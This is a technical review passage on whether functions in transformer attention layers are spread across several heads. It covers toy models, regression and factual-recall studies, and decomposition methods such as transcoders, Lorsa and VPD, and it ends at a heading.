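A circuit found on a narrow task may not show what its heads mainly do. In the survey, some heads in the IOI circuit had no features among their top ten that reflected their role in it, possibly because IOI is not their main job. Heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.1 mostly responds when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while 5.5 responds even when only one token matches. When the researchers altered texts so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's remained around 0.45.

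Newer models also contain heads with several functions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies a few heads that attend to more than one kind of relation between tokens, or that improve translation when forced to do so. Examples include two heads in EuroLLM 1.7B and one each in EuroLLM 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. These heads help with different language pairs and different problems, such as choosing the right level of formality. The low count doesn't contradict the GPT-2 survey, because the translation study tested only a short list of relations and could not detect functions outside it. Forcing a head to attend somewhere also shows what the head could contribute, which may differ from what it normally does.

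### What one head can't do with skip-trigrams

The reasons to expect functions spread over several heads begin with a limitation of single heads. A skip-trigram is a pattern [A] ... [B] → [C], in which the current token B and an earlier token A together predict C. In a one-layer model, a head adds this amount to the logit of C:

(attention from B to A) × (effect of A on the logit of C)

The attention weight depends on A and B, and the other factor depends on A and C. Nothing in the product links B to C, so a head that supports "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" also supports "keep ... in bay", the error described earlier. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

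Two heads can avoid the error if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises the probability of "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and raises the probability of "bay". But this solution needs a new head for every continuation, and a model has far more phrases to learn than it has heads.

### Anthropic's first toy model and its correction

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan examined what happens when a model runs out of heads. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens where certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams conflict in the same way as the "keep" phrases. A head attends from several tokens to the same earlier token, but the right output depends on which token it attends from. The note calls such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit receives no information about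 the token the head attends from.

When a model had more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, it stored each one across at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation calls for caution, because seeing only part of a circuit in superposition can be misleading. They did not yet understand the algorithm their model had learned.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. It needs no more than two heads for a large number of such skip-trigrams. Applied to the "keep" phrases, it works like this:

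1. Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and predicts as though "keep" had appeared earlier. It always raises "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at".
2. Head 1 attends to "keep" if it is in the text, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output.

| Text so far | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep ... in" | Raises "mind" | Nothing | Raises "mind" |
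| "keep ... at" | Raises "bay" | Nothing | Raises "bay" |
| "... in", without "keep" | Raises "mind" | Lowers "mind" equally | Nothing |
| "... at", without "keep" | Raises "bay" | Lowers "bay" equally | Nothing |

Trained models divided the work less neatly. Each head handled part of the list, so the same head could make the predictions for some skip-trigrams and do the canceling for others.

The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. Either way, the algorithm is a problem for studies of single heads, because neither head contains the rule that "mind" follows "in" when "keep" came earlier. Head 0 by itself seems to associate "in" with "mind" in every context, and head 1 by itself seems only to suppress "mind". The dependence between them arises because the model adds their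 outputs, not from composition, since both heads are in the same layer.

The task in this first model is also flawed evidence about real models, because it uses skip-trigrams that a single head can't combine, which forces the model to use several heads. In a 2023 reply, Greenspan and Wynroe built a toy model of attention superposition with OV-coherent skip-trigrams, where the token that a head attends to is enough to determine the output. The conflict between "in" and "at" never arises in such a task, so any sharing between heads must have another cause.

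### Five attention functions in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that follows the earlier theory of superposition more closely. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly started with five attention functions, each with its own attention pattern A_f and value-output map W_f. They then had a smaller model with two heads imitate all five.

For each sample, they filled the residual stream with random numbers and drew a random attention pattern for every function. The target was the sum of the five functions' outputs, with negative entries set to zero. The smaller model learned two numbers for each function f, which form a vector m_f and determine how much of that function goes into each head. It used the same numbers to mix the attention patterns and the maps. Multiplying this out gives the model's output at position i, before the negative entries are set to zero:

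Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) Σ_j A_f,ij W_g x_j

When f and g are the same, the term is a function the model should perform. When they differ, the term moves information along one function's attention pattern but transforms it with another function's map, which is an error. The errors would all vanish if the five vectors were perpendicular to each other, but a plane has room for only two such vectors. For example, if the five vectors had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, m_f · m_g would be 0.31 for neighboring functions and −0.81 for other pairs.

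After training, the five vectors formed a geometric arrangement much like those in the group's earlier toy models of features in superposition. This happened with sparse maps, which are matrices of mostly zeros, but signs of superposition tended to disappear with dense ones. Judging by the formula, this may be because a sparse map affects only a few entries of the output, so its errors are less likely to interfere with the other functions.

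This model shows that two heads can hold compressed versions of five functions. It is weaker evidence that transformers learn to do this, because the researchers supplied the five attention patterns ready-made. A real head must compute its pattern from queries and keys, and the softmax would prevent it from mixing patterns so freely.

### Heads tuned to one another

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from a model that had to learn its own queries and keys. The model is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads, trained on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images with their labels, followed by a third image that the model has to label. The third image is from the same class as one of the first two. There are 12,800 classes, and each keeps the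 same label throughout training.

By the end of training, the model had memorized which label goes with which class. Heads in the second layer attend from the third image to its correct label and copy it, even if the researchers pair that label with the wrong image. In effect, eight heads with only eight dimensions each store thousands of skip-trigrams.

All eight heads behave alike on average, though they can differ considerably on individual sequences. They all seem imperfect, because their attention to the correct label levels off at about 0.8 instead of approaching 1. To find out whether this imperfection serves a purpose, the researchers sharpened one head at a time by multiplying its attention scores by a constant, which makes the softmax favor the highest score more strongly. Sharpening a head improved performance when it was the only one active in its layer, but often made the model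 worse when all the heads were active.

An example with two heads shows how this can happen. Each number is one head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one, and the model answers correctly if the sum over both heads is positive.

| Sequence | Head A | Head B | Sum | Head A with its scores tripled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
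| 2 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.54 | −0.04 |

Sharpening raises head A's average from 0.10 to 0.16, so the head looks better by itself. But on sequence 2, head B can no longer outweigh head A's mistake. A researcher who studied only head A might conclude that training had stopped too early, but head A's weak preference lets head B correct it.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the skip-trigrams are in superposition, but they call the evidence preliminary and the suggestion somewhat speculative. The example above works without superposition, for any group of heads that make different mistakes and vote on the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the heads complement one another, unlike the induction heads in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, whose contributions simply added up. The experiment doesn't establish how the model stores the individual skip-trigrams.

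Earlier in training, the same second-layer heads worked as induction heads, and the model copied the label of the matching image in the sequence instead of using memorized labels. Their function changed because first-layer heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model hardly changed its behavior, except at the very start of training. Nearly identical second-layer heads can therefore support two strategies, depending on the first layer's output.

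The final strategy still depends on the first layer, even though a one-layer model can learn the same strategy. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. Removing the output from the queries left accuracy at 95.4%.

### One head with opposite signs in two tasks

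A regression model is a cleaner example because its weights are simple enough to write down. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer attention models to predict a number y from a vector x. Each input contains 40 examples of x and y that follow the same linear rule, then a new x. Each head compares the new x with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their y values.

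For one task, predicting a value for a new x by fitting a linear rule to examples, the model needs two heads. A positive head gives more weight to examples similar to the new x and adds its average to the prediction, while a negative head gives more weight to dissimilar examples and subtracts its average. The difference between the two averages approximates one step of gradient descent, a standard way to fit a linear rule, and predicts better than a single head can.

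The researchers then gave the model two tasks. Each x has six entries. Task 1 depends on entries 1 to 4, and Task 2 depends on entries 3 to 6. With four heads, the model learned a separate pair for each task. With three heads, it couldn't do that, but it learned to make essentially the same predictions. All three heads contributed to both tasks, and head 3 was negative for Task 1 and positive for Task 2.

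To see how three heads can be enough, let ω_j be how strongly a head compares entry j, and let μ_n be the factor that scales the head's average when it is added to the prediction for task n. When the ω values are small and there are many examples, the model's overall use of entry j for task n is the sum of μ_n ω_j over the heads. The values below are invented round numbers on an arbitrary scale, but they follow much the same pattern as the trained weights.

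| | ω, entries 1–2 | ω, entries 3–4 | ω, entries 5–6 | μ, Task 1 | μ, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For Task 1, entries 1 and 2 receive (−1)(0) + (2)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. Entries 3 and 4 also receive 3, and entries 5 and 6 receive 0, as they should. For Task 2, the totals for the same three pairs are 0, 3 and 3. Each column of μ also sums to zero, which removes any constant part of the heads' averages.

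Head 1 has the right pattern for Task 2, and head 2 has the right pattern for Task 1, but each also contributes to the other task, where it uses two irrelevant entries. In Task 2, for example, head 2 uses entries 1 and 2, and head 3 cancels their effect by contributing the opposite amount. Ablating head 3 would make the model use irrelevant entries in both tasks, but its weights alone don't show that its function is to cancel these contributions.

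He and colleagues call this superposition and expect it whenever a model has more than two heads but fewer than two per task. They tested only the case with two tasks and three heads, and the learned pattern varied between training runs. With two heads, the model used one compromise rule for both tasks, with slightly more weight on the two entries that the tasks share.

### Why a layer might need many small heads

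Theory gives separate reasons for a layer to have many heads. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that a single head, followed by a neural network, can approximate almost any function if its vectors are large or precise enough. But if only a linear classifier follows the head, no single head can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two heads that are each easy to understand can compute it together. One outputs the larger bit, the other outputs the smaller, and XOR is the difference between their outputs.

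In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler asks how many relations between tokens a layer can store in its queries and keys. Suppose each item should attend to exactly one other item, so the model doesn't need to look at several places at once. If there are far more items than dimensions in the residual stream, their vectors overlap, and each relation stored in a head adds a little noise to the scores of the others. This noise grows with the number of relations in that head.

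Splitting a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads reduces this noise, up to a point. In Adler's simplified model, the best number of heads grows in proportion to m divided by the width of the residual stream. Experiments confirmed this trend, and several heads still had an advantage in a full one-layer transformer trained with GPT-2's embeddings. The advantage also requires some competition between heads, because if the model only added up their raw scores, several heads would be equivalent to one large head.

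In Adler's simplified model, one head is enough to detect a relation, and each head stores many relations. The theory therefore gives a better reason to expect polysemantic heads than to expect attention superposition, where a function is spread over several heads. Adler notes, however, that storing an important relation in several heads could reduce noise.

### Heads that add up in factual recall

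Some functions in real language models require several heads. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's direct effect by the tokens it attends to, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. They classed a head as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its effect came from the subject ("The Colosseum") as from the relation ("is in the country of"), and as a relation head if the ratio was reversed.

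A subject head extracts facts about the subject even when they don't answer the question. One such head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. A relation head raises many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Simple numbers illustrate how the two combine:

| | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads add | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads add | 2 | 0 | 2 |
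| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group identifies "Italy" on its own, but their sum does. Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and make both kinds of contribution, and MLPs also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Most of these components aren't enough to produce the correct answer alone.

The study also points out that work on the IOI task measures the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which leaves out every component that raises both logits equally. The IOI circuit therefore doesn't explain how the model determines that a name should come next.

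A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar arrangement, in which several heads each make words related to basketball, such as "NBA", more likely when they read a basketball feature. The same heads produce baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature. The heads perform this function together, but one can still see what each head contributes.

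### What would count as attention superposition

In their May 2026 paper, Luger and colleagues say they suspect that some attention functions are spread over several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". By their strict standard, the behavior must be hard to interpret in any one of the heads and become clear only when one looks at a few heads that jointly attend between the same tokens. It isn't enough for several heads to work together.

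By this standard, the heads that predict line breaks in Claude Haiku 3.5 do not qualify, because each one makes sense by itself, even though they carry out a complex behavior together. The subject and relation heads in Pythia fail for the same reason. The regression model comes closer, since head 3's weights make little sense without the other two heads, but it is a small model trained on artificial data. Luger and colleagues doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads. They would prefer to find a real example first and then build a toy model that reproduces it.

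The lack of a confirmed example is weak evidence that attention superposition is rare, because most methods would not find it. Researchers tend to publish on heads they can explain. The survey of GPT-2 small deliberately used features that depend mostly on one head, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this would miss behavior that relies on several heads. The standard for an example also depends on what researchers find hard to interpret, so a better account of one head could rule out an apparent example.

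Luger and colleagues describe another possible example, based on a feature for Hebrew text that earlier work found in MLP neurons. Several heads might each have an obvious function where they are strongly active, and also share a further function that consists entirely of weak activity across all of them. A researcher who examined the heads one at a time, starting with the texts on which each is most active, would find a satisfactory explanation for every head and miss the shared function.

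## Splitting an attention layer into units other than heads

A method that starts from the whole attention layer might find a function that several heads share, even if it can't be seen in any one of them. Several such methods divide a layer into hundreds or thousands of small units, each of which can draw on one head or several. Counting the heads that contribute to each unit gives an estimate of how often functions are spread across heads, although the count depends on how the method defines a unit.

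### Features of a layer's combined output

The earliest of these methods is the attention-output autoencoder, which Kissane and colleagues trained for every layer of GPT-2 small. Each head in a layer averages its value vectors into a vector of 64 entries. The researchers took these vectors before they were multiplied by W_O, joined those from all 12 heads into one vector of 768 entries, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as a sum of a few features. This allowed a feature to span several heads, which would have been impossible with a separate autoencoder for each head.

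One unit is therefore a direction d with 768 entries, 64 for each head. If d_k is the part that belongs to head k, the head's share of the feature is

share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + ... + ‖d_12‖)

If a feature's parts have norms of 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and 0 for the rest, the feature belongs 57% to the first head and 43% to the second.

An average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing the layer's output with the reconstruction kept 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the loss, measured against zero ablation. The researchers judged 80% of a sample of features interpretable. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, about 90 features were active at a time, and they judged 66% of the sampled features interpretable.

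A feature that spans two heads is not in itself evidence of superposition. If two induction heads often copy the same word at the same time, an autoencoder can represent both outputs with one feature instead of two, even though each head can be understood alone.

### Features that mix attention patterns

An autoencoder of this kind starts from what the heads have already moved. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from its input, again through sparse features. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, adapted transcoders to attention and trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Their multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream at every position. Each feature f then works in three steps:

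1. An encoder computes the feature's activation a_f(j) at each position j.
2. The feature moves its activations along its own attention pattern, a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns.
3. The feature writes the result at position i along a single direction d_f.

If c_fh is the weight of head h in the mixture, the feature's output at position i is

Σ_j (Σ_h c_fh A^h_ij) a_f(j) d_f

The transcoder learns the weights c_fh and uses the same ones for every text, whereas the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues depend on the prompt. An additional pattern lets a feature act on its own position without moving information between positions.

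Many features had readable attention patterns. One attended to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had almost identical weights. Weights can also be negative. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the researchers did not know why.

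To test whether functions are spread over heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

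Parallel heads could produce the same gap. Suppose two induction heads attend to "Susie", with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and both copy it. An unrestricted transcoder can represent this with one feature that adds the two patterns. The restricted version needs a feature for each head, so the number of features doubles even though both heads are easy to interpret. Four such heads would explain a factor of four. The loss of interpretability is harder to explain this way, because a feature tied to one interpretable head should be interpretable too.

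Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether they could study what a head moves separately from where it attends. They trained features as an ordinary autoencoder would, ignoring attention, and then moved each one through a single head. These features did somewhat better than the single-head transcoder's when very few were active, but otherwise did no better and sometimes much worse, and they were harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the two parts of a head's function are probably linked, although a less direct comparison supported this only weakly.

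### Two layers at once

A function could also be spread over heads in different layers. To look for this, Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on value vectors, which represent the information heads extract from each position before attention moves it. They trained one on layer 4, one on layer 10 and a third on both together. These layers contained the model's clearest induction heads.

To reach the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. Jermyn and colleagues called this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

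But the result may reflect what the layers read rather than what their heads do. A feature that enters the residual stream in layer 3 and remains until layer 11 can appear in the value vectors of both layer 4 and layer 10. The joint autoencoder has to represent it only once, so if every feature persisted in this way, it would need exactly half as many features as two separate autoencoders combined. The heads in the two layers could still attend to different positions and perform unrelated functions, because the comparison does not use attention weights.

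The way the researchers combined the separate errors may also have favored the joint autoencoder. They added the two errors and divided by √2, so two errors of 0.20 become 0.28, although their average is 0.20.

### Thousands of small heads

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one made of many simple heads. Some of the new heads learned skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy and the training problems were hard to solve. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar idea work with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa.

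A Lorsa layer receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict that layer's output. In Pythia-160M, it replaces each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 units, of which only the 64 most active contribute to the output at a given position. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at a given position.

Each unit works like an attention head whose value-output map has rank one. It reads the stream along one direction v and writes along one direction w. Its activation at position i is

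z_i = Σ_j A_ij (v · x_j)

and it adds z_i w to the stream. Its queries and keys have as many dimensions as those of an original head, 64 in Pythia-160M. To save parameters, 64 units share each set of query and key weights.

He and colleagues then estimated which original heads each unit in Pythia-160M came from. They counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90% of the unit's output:

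| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and imply that about half of the units are spread over several heads. The main text gives the share as about 25%, which would match the last two rows alone, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The share also depends on the cutoff, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread over at least two.

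One of these units predicts the word "you" by induction. Its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which are induction heads. It counts as spread out, but each head's part is easy to understand. The table doesn't distinguish units like this from units that make sense only across several heads.

Lorsa can also divide functions more finely than heads do. Given the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa units in Llama-3.1-8B carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. No unit identifies the number by itself, but a researcher can describe each unit separately and add up the results, as with the subject and relation heads in Pythia-2.8B.

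Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, automated scores favored Lorsa in six, autoencoders in three and neither in 15. But early attempts to find units linked by Q- or K-composition failed. This is a serious gap for a method meant to explain attention, since induction depends on K-composition.

Most Lorsa units were also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random initialization. Initializing each group of units from a matching original head, using that head's query and key weights and the directions it uses, sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved the fit. However, units initialized from one head may stay tied to it, so this method could also reduce the number that appear to be spread across heads.

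In February 2026, the research group behind Lorsa combined it with MLP transcoders to replace both attention and MLP layers, according to the project page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace circuits through such a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Splitting the weights themselves

The methods so far train new units to reproduce a model's activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the model's existing weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The paper applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six 128-dimensional heads per layer.

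VPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components and a small remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component reads along v_c and writes along u_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, but the components and the remainder always sum to the original weights.

Many such sums exist, so the training has to select a useful one. A second network estimates each component's importance at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then weaken the components and penalize any change in the model's predictions. A component with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from 0 to 1. They choose some of these strengths at random and others adversarially, by searching for values that change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties favor solutions in which few components are important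 at each position.

VPD requires that the unimportant components can be removed in any combination. This matters when components cancel each other out, for example when one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only this might discard them. VPD also tests removing only one, so it has to treat both as important.

The same rule could hide a backup. If B is a backup for A, A alone produces the same output as A and B together, so VPD can mark A as important and B as unnecessary.

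VPD used about 10,000 components in this model, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. The query weights of all six heads in a layer form a single matrix, so each query component has 128 entries for every head and spans all six unless training sets all of a head's entries to zero. In layer 1, the second of the four layers, most query and key components had nonzero weights in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues called this only weak evidence that the heads compute something together, and went on to study particular components.

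### One pair of components for the previous token

The largest query component in layer 1, number 316, was important at 96.7% of positions, and the largest key component, number 329, at 99.8%. Let a_q and a_k be how strongly these components respond at the query and key positions. The pair then adds the following to head h's attention score at distance Δ, up to a constant scale:

a_q a_k (u_q^h)ᵀ R(Δ) u_k^h

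where u_q^h and u_k^h are the entries that belong to head h, and R(Δ) is the rotation from rotary position encoding. If both components respond about equally to every token, this amount depends only on distance.

For example, suppose the two vectors line up at a distance of one token, and each additional token of distance rotates them by 30 degrees relative to each other. Suppose also that head A has larger weights than head B.

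| Distance | Added to head A's score | Added to head B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −4 | −2 |

Both heads favor the previous token, and setting the query component to zero removes this preference from both. In this example, the preference would return at longer distances, but in a real head it may not, because a real head combines many rotations at different speeds.

In the trained model, the pair raised attention at short distances in most heads of the layer. Head 1 is the most obvious previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend substantially to that token. Ablating query component 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating the other query components had no distinguishable effect.

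The same query component also works with a key component for punctuation, newlines and similar tokens, so ablating the query component disturbs more than previous-token attention. In a more specific test, the researchers subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores, which also removed attention to recent tokens across the heads.

These interventions are good evidence that one pair of components produces the behavior in most of the layer, but weaker evidence that the heads work as a unit. Suppose six heads had each learned their own previous-token rule, and all happened to read the same direction v to form their queries. Their query matrices would be u¹vᵀ, u²vᵀ, ..., u⁶vᵀ, which stack into a single rank-one matrix. VPD could then record one component, whether or not the heads depend on one another.

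### What the heads carry

If the heads attend to the same place, they might be redundant. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV maps of every head in the layer except head 4, which contributes little to previous-token attention. They measured how much the heads' subspaces overlap, giving more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary.

The subspaces that the heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and those they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads therefore seem to carry largely different information from the previous token. Even random subspaces overlap somewhat, though. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a direction in one head's 128-dimensional subspace has on average a sixth of its squared length in another random subspace of the same size.

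Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses several heads to read more of the residual stream than a single head could. A single head reads at most 128 of the stream's 768 directions, while five heads could read up to 640. The researchers say the overlap measurements only "weakly" suggest this, and they did not trace how later layers use the information.

Other behaviors in the same layer are spread out to different degrees:

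| Query component responds to | Key component responds to | Where the pair acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Most heads, at short distances |
| Nearly every token | Punctuation, newlines and similar tokens | Most heads, at distances that differ between heads |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" | Mainly head 3, with a little in head 5 |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "there", "here" and "it" | Mainly head 3, with a little in head 5 |

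In the second row, head 4 attends to punctuation many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to punctuation a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only to very recent punctuation. The last two rows show that VPD doesn't spread every function over the whole layer, even though its components can span all six heads. These pairs help the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", but not very precisely, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

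### Parallel work or superposition

The previous-token result doesn't meet the strict criterion for attention superposition described in the previous section, which requires a function to be hard to interpret in any one head. Head 1's attention pattern alone identifies it as a previous-token head, and other heads show the same preference. These heads seem to work in parallel, using the same rule for where to attend but carrying different information. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that the result meets the criterion, and they reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers where the computations outnumber the heads that share them.

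Studying head 1 alone would still give an incomplete account. A researcher could correctly describe it as a previous-token head and ablate it, but several other heads would keep the same attention behavior. The researcher would also miss that one direction in the residual stream feeds the queries of all these heads, so changing that direction could disturb them all at once.

Jermyn and colleagues concluded from their transcoders and value autoencoders that models do have attention superposition, both within and across layers. They based this on averages over many features. In a later paper, Luger and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier one, are more cautious and use a stricter standard. They require a specific function that researchers have worked out in full, and neither the Lorsa counts nor the VPD result provides one.

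### Copying in hundreds of pieces

Luger and colleagues object that attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction, although some functions need many. A head that copies anything it finds in a 64-dimensional subspace has a value-output map of rank 64, so reproducing it takes at least 64 rank-one units. In practice it can take many more, because the units tend to specialize in particular content. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction, and Lorsa has separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Each of these is easy to describe, but listing them separately obscures that one head may be performing one operation.

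Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow and broad functions. They grouped transcoder features with similar head weights, since features with the same attention pattern can differ only in what they move. Group sizes varied smoothly, whereas many small groups and a few large ones would be expected if skip-trigrams need one direction and copying needs many. This suggests that no single rank suits every function, and they proposed giving different features different numbers of dimensions. They had designed their unsuccessful replacement layer with this problem in mind, using a penalty that should split unrelated skip-trigrams into rank-one heads but keep induction together in one larger head.

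He and colleagues defend rank-one units by arguing that each reads and writes only one or a few features. They acknowledge that 64 units with shared query and key weights closely resemble one ordinary head, except that only a few can be active at once. They still treat the units as separate because those in the same group often have related but distinct functions, and sometimes have functions with no apparent relation.

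VPD's components also have rank one, but researchers can combine them into larger ones. The current procedure combines components that are important at the same positions, so it may fail to join the query and key parts of an induction head, which act at different positions.

### Where the attention patterns come from

The methods differ more in how they treat attention patterns than in how they treat outputs.

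| Method | Source of the attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The original heads, before the autoencoder begins |
| Multi-token transcoder | Weighted sums of the original heads' patterns |
| Value autoencoder | None, since it reads values before attention |
| Lorsa | New query and key weights, shared by groups of units |
| VPD | The original query and key weights, split into components |

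The first three can't explain why a head attends where it does, as Kissane et al. and Jermyn et al. acknowledge. This is a large omission for a head like the poetry induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose specialization lies entirely in its QK circuit.

Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, allowing each query feature to interact with only one key feature. They found about a thousand useful pairs. Nearly all were for induction, and some matched surnames or syllables rather than whole tokens. The other pairs contributed almost nothing, and adding more pairs did not improve the fit. They suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs may not be enough to reproduce attention patterns, and began to test pairs with more dimensions.

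He and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Lorsa's fit became much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so its attention patterns are new but no simpler than the original ones. When they froze the query and key weights at their original values, 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output was unexplained, compared with 11.2% when those weights were trained. They infer that Lorsa learns something the original weights do not contain. The difference shows that the new patterns suit Lorsa slightly better, but not that they are closer to how the original model works.

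VPD addresses where heads attend because it splits the model's own query and key weights. QK attributions also address this, but one prompt at a time.

### Whether the units match the original mechanism

A replacement layer can produce the same output as the original but compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms give the same result. A Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M has 18 million parameters, eight times as many as the attention layer it replaces, so it can implement solutions that the original could not.

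*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one such failure in a small model whose mechanism was known. The transcoders represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behavior but hid the intermediate steps. These transcoders replace MLPs, so the result doesn't apply directly to attention, but a similar error in attention would hide composition between heads.

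Bushnaq and colleagues reply that VPD avoids much of this problem because every combination of its components is a possible set of weights for the original model. They also tested whether VPD produces narrower units when more components are available. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as they raised the number available from half to four times the usual number. With ordinary transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

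VPD still does not reproduce the model exactly. The original model's loss is 2.71 nats. Keeping only the important components raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under strong adversarial tests, which search for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant components. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Weakening certain combinations of these components can therefore change the output drastically.

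The researchers want to make VPD more robust but argue against aiming for complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects that never matter in normal use. They don't know how much robustness is enough. A forum post about the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says that adversarial tests seemed important for identifying which components mattered.

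Luger and colleagues propose testing decomposition methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. They expect a successful method to give each function of the line width head its own unit, but to keep the answer selection head as a single unit with many output directions. Methods limited to rank-one outputs cannot keep that head whole.

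## How an explanation of one head can mislead, and how to test it

Researchers have not yet agreed on a better unit than the head for analyzing attention layers, so most explanations still describe individual heads. Many of these explanations rely on an inference that can fail: that a head does the same thing on all inputs as it does on one task, that a head is unimportant if ablating it changes little, or that a successful patch shows where the model performs a computation.

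### Labels that depend on the data

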